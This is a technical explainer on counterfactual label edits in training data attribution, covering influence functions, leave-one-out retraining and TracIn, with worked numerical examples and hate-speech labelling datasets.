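# Counterfactual label edits: how a prediction would change if training labels were different

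## What is asked when a training label is changed

A counterfactual label edit is a real or imagined change to the label of a training example, made to learn how a model's prediction for a particular case would have differed. The edit changes the answer the model learns to give for that example but leaves the text, image or record itself the same. The idea belongs to training data attribution, the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. It descends from the work of statisticians in the 1970s and 1980s who measured how far a single observation could shift a regression line.

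In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) trained a linear model on 9,632 forum posts to separate hate speech from other posts. The model wrongly classified the post "The people who can stop it are the ones who pay their wages" as hate. One training post, which consisted of the single word "Worker", was also wrongly labeled hate. A model trained with that one label corrected classifies the first post correctly. Yang and colleagues had deliberately flipped 1,000 labels, including this one, so the example illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how often one label decides a prediction.

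In ordinary hate-speech data, some labels are already in doubt. For the dataset HateXplain, three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority vote became the label. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. Where the vote was two to one, the label could have been different if a single annotator had changed their mind. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) lists 48 hate-speech datasets that settle such disagreements by simple majority. If a model trained on such data flags someone's post, that person may reasonably ask what the model would have predicted if those labels had been different.

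### Examples, losses and influence

A training example $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ is an input $x_i$ and the label $y_i$ that the model is taught to give it. A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, $\theta$. A loss measures how badly the model's prediction misses a label. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all training examples.

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a very simple model ignores the text of a post and gives every post the same score $\theta$, where 1 stands for hate and 0 for harmless. The five training posts have labels 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the loss on each is the squared difference $(\theta - y_i)^2$. The mean of the labels, 0.6, minimizes the average loss. For a post with label 1, the residual, which is the difference between the label and the prediction, is then 0.4.

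The gradient of a loss is how fast the loss rises or falls as the parameters change. At a score of 0.6, each of the three posts with label 1 has a gradient of −0.8, so a higher score would reduce its loss, while each of the two posts with label 0 has a gradient of +1.2, so a lower score would reduce its loss. These gradients add up to zero, which is why training stops there. If one label changes, they no longer add up to zero and the score has to change.

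How far the parameters move depends on the curvature of the training loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as they move. When a label edit changes the gradient, the parameters have to move further to bring it back to zero where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves strongly. In the crude model the curvature is a single number, 2. A model with many parameters has one such number for every pair of parameters, and the table of these numbers is called the Hessian matrix, written $H$. With a million parameters, the gradient has a million entries and the Hessian has a trillion.

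Retraining means training a fresh model on the changed data. It supplies the reference against which researchers check every quicker method. To measure what one example contributes, they train once with it and once without it, and compare the loss at a test case, the input whose prediction is in question. If $D$ is the training data and $\theta_D$ the parameters that training on $D$ produces, the influence of example $z_i$ on test case $z_t$ is

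$$I(z_i, z_t) = L(z_t;\, \theta_{D \setminus z_i}) - L(z_t;\, \theta_D),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $D \setminus z_i$ is the data without $z_i$. Doing this for each example in turn is leave-one-out retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 called it case deletion diagnostics.

A training example has positive influence if it lowers the loss on the test case, so that removing it raises the loss. In the crude model, a test post with label 1 has a loss of $(0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.16$. Removing one of the hate posts lowers the score to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.25, so that post has an influence of +0.09. Removing one of the harmless posts raises the score to 0.75 and lowers the loss to about 0.06, so that post has an influence of about −0.10. The sign convention varies across the literature.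 *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), for instance, gives an example a positive value when extra weight on it raises the test loss, which is the reverse of the usage here.

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the test case's label in this formula need not be the true one. If the model's prediction is wrong, the predicted class can be used instead, and the training examples with positive influence are then the ones that support the mistake.

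### Removal, addition and label edit

One can delete an example from a training set, add a new one, or keep an example's input and change its label. In the crude model, with the test post again labelled 1, the three changes compare as follows.

| Change | Training labels afterwards | Number of examples | Score | Loss at the test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
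| Removal of a post with label 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Addition of a post with label 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Label edit from 1 to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The edit takes away a vote for hate and supplies a vote against it, and the number of examples stays the same. Its effect has the same form as leave-one-out influence, with the relabelled data in place of the reduced data:

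$$L(z_t;\, \theta_{D,\, y_i \to y_i^*}) - L(z_t;\, \theta_D),$$

where $y_i^*$ is the new label. Here the effect is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, against 0.09 for the removal.

The appropriate change depends on what is wrong with the data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) recommends relabelling examples when the labels behind an error are mistaken, removing them when the right label is too much a matter of chance, and adding examples when no strong one supports the desired behaviour. Posts with disputed labels fit this scheme badly. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts on which annotators had split between hate speech and offensive, and compared the words each annotator had marked as the reason for their label. In 58.2% of the pairs that disagreed on the label, the marked words overlapped by more than half, and some pairs had marked exactly the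 same words. This looks more like two people drawing the line in different places than like one of them misreading the post, though with three annotators per post, Muhumuza and colleagues grant that they cannot rule out noise. A new label is therefore sometimes a correction and sometimes only the other defensible answer. It can also be an arbitrary choice made to see how much a prediction depends on the example. The calculation is the same in all of these cases, but it supports different conclusions.

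### A different model, not a different case

The phrase "counterfactual explanation" usually refers to an account of how a model's decision would change if facts about the case were different and the model stayed the same. This sense goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), whose *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. With a label edit, the applicant still earns £30,000, and the question is whether a model trained on different labels would have made a different decision.

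Mucsányi and colleagues write a prediction as $\text{Model}(x;\, \theta(z_1, \ldots, z_n))$, a function of the test input $x$ and, through the parameters $\theta$, of every training example. An explanation that varies only $x$ cannot reveal that a decision relies on defective training data.

The two kinds of answer also serve different people. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. A loan applicant can try to earn more but can't change the lender's training labels, so a label edit is little help in getting a better decision. It is better suited to contesting one. Yang and colleagues argue that a decision such as banning a user for hate speech deserves a second look if correcting a few wrong labels would reverse the classification it was based on.

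### Fixing the question

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the question "What would the model have predicted?" has a definite answer only after three choices are made: the output to measure, the change to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model. They call these choices a specification. If $B$ is the chosen output, the effect is the expected value of $B$ after the change minus $B$ before it. Leave-one-out influence is the effect when $B$ is the loss, the change is the removal of one training example, and the process is full retraining.

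Even in the simplest setting, the measured effect of an edit depends on which output is measured. In their hate-speech experiments, Yang and colleagues class a post as hate when its predicted probability exceeds 0.25. If an edit lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.30, the probability halves but the predicted class doesn't change.

A counterfactual question about a training label needs to specify the new label. A HateXplain post labeled "hate speech" could be relabeled "offensive" or "normal", and there is no reason to expect the same result from both changes.

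The training process is the choice people most easily forget to state. A company that discovers a wrong label can train a new model from scratch or give the existing model a few more training steps on the corrected example. The existing model has already learned from the wrong label, and a few steps may not undo that. Training also usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on predicting the effect of deleting training data, therefore separates the question about one particular model from the question about training in general. Answering the first requires holding the random choices fixed and changing only the data, while answering the second requires averaging over many runs. An edit might flip the prediction of a deployed model but barely change the average across runs.

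Two methods can therefore rank the same training examples differently without either being wrong. Li and colleagues also found this in experiments, and they argue that a method should be compared only with a reference that shares its specification.

### Where the question comes from, and why nobody retrains for every edit

Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) asked the question that gives this subject its name, which is how a prediction would change if they edited the labels of the most influential training examples. They tested their answers by retraining. Most earlier studies of influence had examined the effect of removing an example. Their paper, *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023, deals with models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. According to Yang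 and colleagues, two groups had already derived the underlying calculation, the effect of relabelling on a model's loss, in 2021, one to make models forget data and the other to repair noisy labels.

Editing only the most influential examples requires knowing beforehand which ones they are. Brophy and colleagues note that an example that has a large effect when removed may have a smaller one when its label is flipped. They therefore adapted leave-one-out retraining to label edits by relabeling one example, retraining the model, measuring the effect, and restoring the old label before moving on to the next example.

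For a training set of $n$ examples, leave-one-out retraining takes $n + 1$ training runs. With $K$ possible labels, trying every change to a single label, one at a time, takes $n(K - 1) + 1$. HateXplain, with 15,383 training posts and three labels, would need 30,767 runs, or about seven months on one machine at ten minutes a run. The runs are independent, so they can go in parallel, and the models can be reused for any later test case if they are all saved.

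When the effect of one example is smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs, only an average over many runs will reveal it. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the error one will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution methods for large models, used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing just 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT2-small. That language model dates from 2019 and is tiny by present standards. Each of 50 random seeds required one model trained on all the data and 50 models trained with one example missing.

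Computing exact answers for every combination of label changes is infeasible. The 9,632 posts in the hate-speech experiment form more than 46 million pairs, and with two classes, the number of ways to relabel some or all of the posts has 2,900 digits. Adding up the effects of single changes is not a reliable substitute, because a group of related examples often has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects.

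Researchers therefore estimate the effect of changing a label. The best-known tool is the influence function, which predicts where the model's parameters would settle after a small change in the data, without retraining. It combines the gradient at the training example, the gradient at the test case and the Hessian. Most of the methods available to Brophy and colleagues estimated only the effect of removing an example, so the researchers had to estimate a label edit from two such calculations, one for the example with its old label and one for the same example with its new label.

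## Estimating an edit as one removal and one addition

Both calculations start by giving one training example slightly more or less weight than the others and working out where the parameters would then settle.

### From a small change in weight to a new label

Training on $n$ examples minimizes their average loss, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$, so each example carries a weight of $1/n$. Call the parameters at the minimum $\hat\theta$. If one example $z$ receives extra weight $\epsilon$, training minimizes $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead, and the parameters settle a little way off, at $\hat\theta + \Delta$. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the paper that revived this old statistical method for machine learning, find $\Delta$ as follows. At the new minimum the gradient is again zero:

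$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0.$$

When $\Delta$ is small, the first term is close to $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, and $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because training stopped there. In the second term, the contribution of $\Delta$ is a small number times another small number, so one can ignore it. That leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$, or

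$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

With a single parameter, multiplying by the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ means dividing by the curvature. The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth enough to have a Hessian and that the average loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one minimum).

Removing $z$ takes away its whole weight of $1/n$, so $\epsilon = -1/n$ and the parameters move by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal $\epsilon$, so using it for a removal assumes that the parameters change roughly linearly as $\epsilon$ goes from $0$ to $-1/n$.

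A label edit moves weight from $z = (x, y)$ to the relabelled example $z^* = (x, y^*)$. Training then minimizes $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z^*, \theta) - \epsilon L(z, \theta)$, and the same steps with $\epsilon = 1/n$ give

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\left(\nabla L(z^*, \hat\theta) - \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\right).$$

Koh and Liang introduced this transfer of weight for a modified input, such as an image with slightly altered pixels. About labels, they add only that "analogous equations also apply for changes in y" and that the approach is useful for discrete label changes. Although a label cannot change gradually from "harmless" to "hate", the weight can move gradually from one version of the example to the other. Halfway through, the training data in effect contains half an example with each label. Koh and Liang compared their estimates with retraining for removals and also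 retrained on altered images, but they did not run the same check on label edits.

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) used the estimate for label edits in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* to make models forget data. Instead of retraining, they added the estimated change directly to the model's parameters. They proved guarantees for strongly convex losses and relied on experiments for other losses.

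The crude model that gives every post the same score provides a simple check on the formula's sign. Its gradients are −0.8 for label 1 and +1.2 for label 0, and its curvature is 2, so the formula gives $-\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{2} \times (1.2 + 0.8) = -0.2$ for an edit from 1 to 0. This takes the score from 0.6 to 0.4, which matches retraining exactly. The check is useful because two of the main papers contain a misprint here. One line in Koh and Liang has an extra minus sign, although the equations around it have the right sign, and Yang and colleagues print the parameter change without its minus sign. Anyone who copied either line would conclude that relabelling a hate post as harmless makes the model more likely to predict hate.

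### From the parameters to the test case

To get the effect on the loss at a test case $z_t$, one multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of that loss. Influence is positive here when an example lowers the loss, so the estimated influence of $z$ is the rise in loss that its removal would cause:

$$\hat I(z, z_t) = \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(z_t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

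Putting the parameter change for a label edit into the same calculation gives

$$\text{change in loss at } z_t \approx \hat I(z, z_t) - \hat I(z^*, z_t).$$

Brophy and colleagues state the estimate in this form. Influence here is positive when an example lowers the loss, so removing the old example raises the loss by $\hat I(z, z_t)$ and adding the relabelled one lowers it by $\hat I(z^*, z_t)$. In papers that count influence as positive when an example raises the loss, the two terms swap places. Koh and Liang's quantity has that opposite sign and also omits the factor $1/n$.

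In the crude model, with a test post labelled 1, the old example has an estimated influence of 0.064 and the relabelled one −0.096. The predicted rise in loss is the difference, 0.16, while retraining gives 0.20. The estimate of the score was exact, so the 0.04 error comes from the last step, which uses a straight line to approximate the parabolic test loss.

Estimating the change in something other than the test loss only requires a different gradient at the test case. Yang and colleagues use the gradient of the predicted probability because they want to know when that probability crosses a threshold. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) starts from the same formula for an altered label but replaces the test loss with measures of how unequally a model performs across groups of people.

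The influence of $z^*$ can be calculated even though $z^*$ was never in the training data. The formula requires the trained parameters, the Hessian of the original training loss, and the gradient of the loss at $z^*$. The first two come from training that has already taken place. The third can be computed for any input and label, since a loss can compare the model's prediction with any label. $\hat I$ estimates how much the loss would rise if an example in the data were removed, or how much it would fall if an absent example were added.

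*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses both removal and addition to choose training data for robots. It scores existing demonstrations of a task by how much the robot's performance would drop without them, using a weight change of $-1/n$, and new demonstrations by how much performance would improve with them, using $+1/n$. To a first approximation, removing and adding a demonstration have equal and opposite effects, so the same calculation works for both. The real effects are not exactly equal and opposite, as a small example will show.

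On graph data, a label edit can be simpler to estimate than a removal, even though it combines a removal and an addition. The training examples are nodes in a network, such as papers linked by citations, and a graph neural network classifies each node partly from its neighbours. Removing a node also removes its links, which changes what the model computes for the neighbours, so an estimate of the removal needs extra terms for them. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (Kumar and Hemachandra, 2025) treats relabelling a node as removing it and adding it back with a new label. If the model passes along neighbouring nodes' inputs but not their labels, the extra terms are the same for the removal and the addition, so they cancel. The links stay in place and only the node's own loss changes.

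### A case in which the estimate is exact

We can fit a line through the origin, $f(x) = wx$, to the three points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 5) by minimizing the squared error, where the first number in each pair is the input and the second is the label. The best slope is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is 15/9, so at the test input $x = 3$ the line predicts 5. If the last label changes from 5 to 0.5, the sum of products drops to 6, the slope becomes 6/9, and the prediction falls by 3, to 2.

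The estimate requires the curvature of the average squared error, which is 6, and the gradients for the old and new labels. The fitted line passes through 3.33 at $x = 2$, so the gradient is $2 \times 2 \times (3.33 - 5) = -6.67$ for the old label, 5, and $2 \times 2 \times (3.33 - 0.5) = 11.33$ for the new label, 0.5. Removing the old example changes the slope by about $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{6} \times (-6.67) = -0.370$, which changes the prediction at $x = 3$ by about −1.111. Adding the relabelled example changes the slope by about −0.630 and the same prediction by about −1.889.

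| Change in the prediction at $x = 3$ | First-order estimate | Exact, each from the full data | Exact, one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing (2, 5) | −1.111 | −2 | −2 |
| Adding (2, 0.5) | −1.889 | −1.308 | −1 |
| Sum | −3 | −3.308 | −3 |

The estimated effects of the removal and the addition are each badly wrong, but their sum is exactly right. Adding the true effects of the two changes, each measured separately from the full data, gives a result that is wrong by 0.308.

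The reason is that removals and additions change the curvature, and the estimate ignores this. The squares of the inputs add up to 9. Removing a point with $x = 2$ lowers the total to 5, so the line moves more than estimated and the prediction falls by 2 instead of 1.111. Adding a point with $x = 2$ to the full data raises the total to 13, so the line moves less than estimated. An edit leaves the inputs unchanged, so the total stays at 9, which is the figure the estimate uses throughout. In the last column, the estimated removal is too small by 0.889 and the estimated addition is too large by the same amount.

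One can also see this without separating the edit into two halves. The prediction at $x = 3$ is a weighted sum of the training labels, in which each weight is $3x_i/9$:

$$f(3) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 5 = 5.$$

The weights depend only on the inputs, so lowering the last label by 4.5 lowers the prediction by two thirds of 4.5, or 3, whatever the other labels are. When each example has several features, the weight on example $i$ is $x_t^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. This weight also doesn't depend on the labels.

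The effects of label edits in least squares also add up exactly. Changing the label of (2, 2) to 0.5 lowers the prediction by 1, changing the label of (2, 5) to 0.5 lowers it by 3, and retraining with both edits gives $5 - 4 = 1$. The effects of removals do not add up this way. Removing (2, 2) alone raises the prediction by 1.6 and removing (2, 5) alone lowers it by 2, for a sum of −0.4, but removing both lowers it by 2.

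According to Koh and Liang, Cadamuro and colleagues looked in 2016 for small sets of training labels that, if changed, would correct a wrong prediction. They solved the problem for ordinary least squares and for Gaussian processes, a more flexible kind of regression, with labels that can take any numerical value. Both methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, provided the settings of the Gaussian process are fixed.

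### How much of this carries over to other models

Logistic regression keeps part of the exactness. It is a linear model whose weighted sum of the inputs passes through an S-shaped curve to give a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. With labels 0 and 1, the gradient at an example is $(p - y)x$ and the Hessian is

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top.$$

This Hessian doesn't depend on the labels, so an edit doesn't change the curvature at the current parameters, just as in least squares. If the label changes from 1 to 0, the difference between the two gradients is $x$, and the parameters move by about $-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}x$. But once the parameters move, all the probabilities $p_i$ change, and so does the curvature, which would stay the same in least squares.

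A logistic version of the crude model shows how large the error is. Its one parameter is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the probability is 0.6, the log-odds are 0.41 and the curvature is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Changing one label from 1 to 0 should lower the log-odds by $\frac{1}{5}/0.24 = 0.83$, and retraining lowers them by 0.81. Removing the same example should lower them by 0.33, and retraining lowers them by 0.41, so the estimate is more accurate for the edit than for the removal here.

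With two labels changed, the estimated log-odds are −1.26 and the true ones are −1.39. With all three changed, only harmless posts remain, so retraining drives the log-odds down without limit, while the estimate is only −2.09, a probability of 0.11. The estimate extrapolates in a straight line from the original parameters, so it doesn't account for how flat the loss becomes further out.

The choice of output also matters here. If one estimates the probability directly, as Yang and colleagues do, each edit in this model lowers it by exactly 0.2, because with no inputs the fitted probability is the share of posts labelled 1. That exactness generally disappears too once the model has inputs.

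In deep networks even the curvature at the current parameters depends on the labels. If a network with parameters $\theta$ produces a score $f$, and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of that score, the Hessian for one example has two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta L = \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial f^2}\, \nabla f\, \nabla f^\top + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\, \nabla^2 f.$$

With the logistic loss, the factor in the first part is $p(1-p)$, which does not contain the label. The factor in the second part is $p - y$, the residual with its sign reversed, so editing the label $y$ changes it immediately. The second part is zero in a linear model because $\nabla^2 f$ is zero, but it is generally nonzero in a deep network.

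The other assumptions fail as well. Training usually ends before it reaches a minimum, and the loss has many minima instead of one. The loss can then curve downwards in some directions, or hardly at all, so the inverse of the Hessian is misleading or doesn't exist. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy, which is to replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant $\lambda$ along its diagonal (damping). The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part of the Hessian, which treats the network's output as linear in its parameters near their current values. The damped matrix always has a usable inverse, and with the logistic loss the curvature is again independent of the labels. But retraining the real network need not follow this linear approximation.

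If training stopped short of a minimum, the estimate may also describe something other than the effect of retraining. Koh and Liang show that it then corresponds, up to a constant that is the same for every example, to the result of changing an example's weight and taking one step from the current parameters towards the bottom of the approximating bowl. In a label edit, the constants for $z$ and $z^*$ cancel. But a single step from an existing model is closer to correcting that model than to training a new one from random parameters.

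In their best-known test on a neural network, they trained a small image classifier, with 2,616 parameters, on a tenth of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They then removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. Predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. Kumar and Hemachandra report correlations between 0.70 and 0.86 for removing single nodes with their graph networks. Both tests covered only removals, so they don't show how accurate the estimate is for an edit. Brophy and colleagues report that the match with retraining is typically poor for larger networks.

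A loss with a sharp corner causes a problem that is easier to fix. The support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible, uses a loss that falls in a straight line to zero and stays there. The second derivative of this loss doesn't show how close an example is to the corner, and Koh and Liang's estimates were far too large. When they rounded off the corner only when computing the estimates, the correlation with the actual effects of removal rose to 0.95.

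### One solve for every candidate edit

Forming the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2$ operations and inverting it another $p^3$, where $p$ is now the number of parameters. Yang and colleagues do both, since their logistic regressions are small enough. With a million parameters, the inversion alone would take about $10^{18}$ operations.

Fortunately, the estimate never needs the inverse on its own. It needs only the product

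$$s_t = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_t, \hat\theta),$$

which is a list of $p$ numbers, and one can find it by solving the linear equations $H s_t = \nabla L(z_t, \hat\theta)$. Standard methods solve them by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a trial vector. A program can do that without ever writing the Hessian down, at about the cost of calculating a gradient. Koh and Liang also used a version that samples training examples at random. On MNIST, with 55,000 training images, it gave accurate results after 50,000 such samples. In the deep networks that Zhu and Cangelosi discuss, this method may need thousands of multiplications for one test case, and they favour an approximation called EK-FAC, which breaks the curvature of each layer into two small matrices that are cheap to invert.

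The solution $s_t$ depends on the test case and not on the edit. The estimated effect of changing $z$ to $z^*$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\, s_t^\top \left(\nabla L(z, \hat\theta) - \nabla L(z^*, \hat\theta)\right),$$

so one solve serves every candidate edit, and each further candidate takes only gradients and a multiplication of two lists. For the HateXplain data, that means one solve per test post and 46,149 gradients, one for each training post with each label, in place of 30,767 training runs. If the question is instead what a single corrected label would do to many different predictions, one can solve for the edit once and multiply the result by the gradient at each test case.

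Cross-entropy, the most common loss in classification, allows a further saving in computation. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. *CHEF* (2021), a method for cleaning uncertain labels, uses the fact that this loss is linear in the label when the label is written as a list of class weights. Once the gradients for the three pure labels are known, the gradient for any mixture of them is their weighted average. A post that two annotators called offensive and one called hate speech could then have the label "two thirds offensive, one third hate speech", and estimating the effect of replacing the majority vote with that label would take almost no extra computation. *CHEF* itself evaluates every possible pure label for each uncertain example and shows human annotators the most harmful examples with a suggested new label.

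Choosing the best new label for an example requires only the influence of the relabelled example, because the influence of the old one is the same for every candidate label. The best label is the one whose relabelled example has the highest influence. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) uses this rule. It pairs the input with each class, calculates each pair's influence on a set of clean examples, and chooses the class that reduces their loss most. With ten classes, at least nine of the ten pairs it scores for each input are not in the training data.

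### Adding up gradients along the training run

A second family of estimates avoids the Hessian altogether by following the training run itself. Suppose that one training step uses example $z$ and moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss at the test case then falls by about $\eta\, \nabla L(z_t, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta)$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from $z$ helps with $z_t$. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these falls over all the steps in which $z$ took part, and call the method TracIn. Because replaying every step is impractical, they usually calculate the products only at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. With checkpoints $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_k$ and step sizes $\eta_1,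 \ldots, \eta_k$, the version for a label edit is

$$\text{change in loss at } z_t \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j\, \nabla L(z_t, \theta_j) \cdot \left(\nabla L(z, \theta_j) - \nabla L(z^*, \theta_j)\right).$$

The sign is the same as before, since TracIn also counts influence as positive when it lowers the loss. TracIn requires no matrix inversion, and training need not have reached a minimum, but it needs gradients at every checkpoint instead of only at the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that using few checkpoints saves work but may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. When Garima and colleagues used the method to find wrong labels among photographs, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs and a later one more trucks, probably because the network learned those classes at different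 times. However, Hammoudeh and Lowd note that using checkpoints removes an arbitrary effect of the full method, which almost certainly gives two identical training examples different scores because training reached them at different moments.

Garima and colleagues say the method can score examples that were never in the training data, but caution that such examples had no effect on the checkpoints. This limits the method for label edits, because every checkpoint comes from a run trained on the old label. A run with the new label would have passed through different parameters, which the sum does not account for.

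Suppose we fit the line through the origin by starting from a slope of zero and taking steps of size 0.1 down the gradient of the average squared error. The sum correctly estimates that the edit from 5 to 0.5 lowers the prediction at $x = 3$ by 1.8 in the first step. But it adds another −1.8 for every later step, so the total is −18 after ten steps and −180 after a hundred, while the true effect levels off at −3. In the real edited run, once the edit lowers the slope, the other points' gradients push it back up. The sum leaves out this effect, which the influence function accounts for through the inverse Hessian.

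Sums of gradient products are therefore better suited to ranking edits than to predicting their size. Garima and colleagues tested such rankings by mislabeling 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranking all the training images by each one's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half when they ranked the images using influence functions, which they had to restrict to the network's last layer. Brophy and colleagues adapted the idea to boosted trees, treating each new tree as a training step.

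## Why relabelling an example differs from deleting it

To first order, relabelling an example has the same effect as removing it with its old label and adding it back with the new one. The model's prediction for the example cancels out of that sum, but the effect of removal alone depends heavily on it. The effects of relabelling and deleting the same example can therefore differ in size by a factor of fifty or more.

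### The residual and the gap between labels

With the gradient for logistic regression, $(p - y)x$, the formulas for a removal and for an edit from $y$ to $y^*$ become

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{removal}} \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}x\,(p - y), \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{edit}} \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}x\,(y^* - y).$$

The effects of removing and relabelling an example differ only in the last factor, which is the residual with its sign reversed for removal and the new label minus the old one for relabelling. Suppose an example has label 0 and the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.02. The factor is then 0.02 for removal and 1 for relabelling, so relabelling moves the parameters fifty times as far. With its current label, the example contributes little to the gradient, so removing it changes little, but with the opposite label it would contribute almost as much as it can. At a probability of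 0.5, relabelling has twice the effect of removal. At 0.98, where the model gives the current label little probability, the two effects are nearly equal.

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, derived that for two-class models trained with cross-entropy, the estimated effect of flipping a label equals the estimated effect of removing the example divided by the size of the residual. The two effects have the same sign, and the residual is at most 1, so the estimated effect of flipping the label is at least as large as that of removing the example.

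Koh and Liang estimated the influence of training images of handwritten 1s and 7s on a test image, once with the residual in the formula and once without it. Without it, many training images that should have had almost no influence received high scores. The formula for removing an example therefore needs the residual, although the correct formula for a label edit omits it.

With several classes, the model produces a score for each class and turns the scores into a list of probabilities $p$. Let $e_y$ be the list with a 1 for class $y$ and 0 everywhere else, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters. Then

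$$\Delta\theta_{\text{removal}} \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}J^\top(p - e_y), \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{edit}} \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}J^\top(e_{y^*} - e_y).$$

The model gives a post labelled "normal" probabilities of 0.02 for hate speech, 0.08 for offensive and 0.90 for normal. The last factors for this post are as follows.

| Change | Hate speech | Offensive | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.10 |
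| Edit to "offensive" | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Edit to "hate speech" | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Deleting an example pushes the model slightly towards each of the other classes, in proportion to the probability it already gives them, while relabelling the example pushes the model towards the new class only. So with three or more classes, the two changes can differ in direction as well as size, and their effects on a test case can even have opposite signs.

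Replacing the label "normal" with the model's own prediction (2% hate speech, 8% offensive and 90% normal) would also give the first row. To first order, removing an example has the same effect as relabelling it with the model's own prediction.

### When removal changes nothing

The difference is clearest when the model fits an example perfectly. A line through the origin fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 2) has a slope of 1 and predicts 3 at $x = 3$. Removing any one or two of the points leaves the prediction at 3, because the remaining points still lie on the same line. Changing the label of one of the last two points from 2 to 5 gives the data from the earlier line-fitting example and raises the prediction to 5.

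*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact formula for removing an example from linear regression, which statisticians have known since the 1970s. The change in the parameters is the prediction error at the removed example, multiplied by its input and by the inverse of the loss curvature computed without that example. If the error is zero, the parameters don't change, however unusual the input. The paper shows that a similar product, of prediction error and uncertainty about the prediction, determines the estimated effect of removal in many other models, including neural networks. In least squares, by contrast, the effect of changing a label by a given amount doesn't depend on how well the model fitted that example beforehand.

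A large effect from an edit therefore shows that the model would learn a lot from the new label, even if it learned almost nothing from the old one. For the example with a residual of 0.02, removing the original accounts for 2% of the edit's estimated effect, and adding the relabelled example accounts for the other 98%. With the three points, adding the relabelled example accounts for the whole effect.

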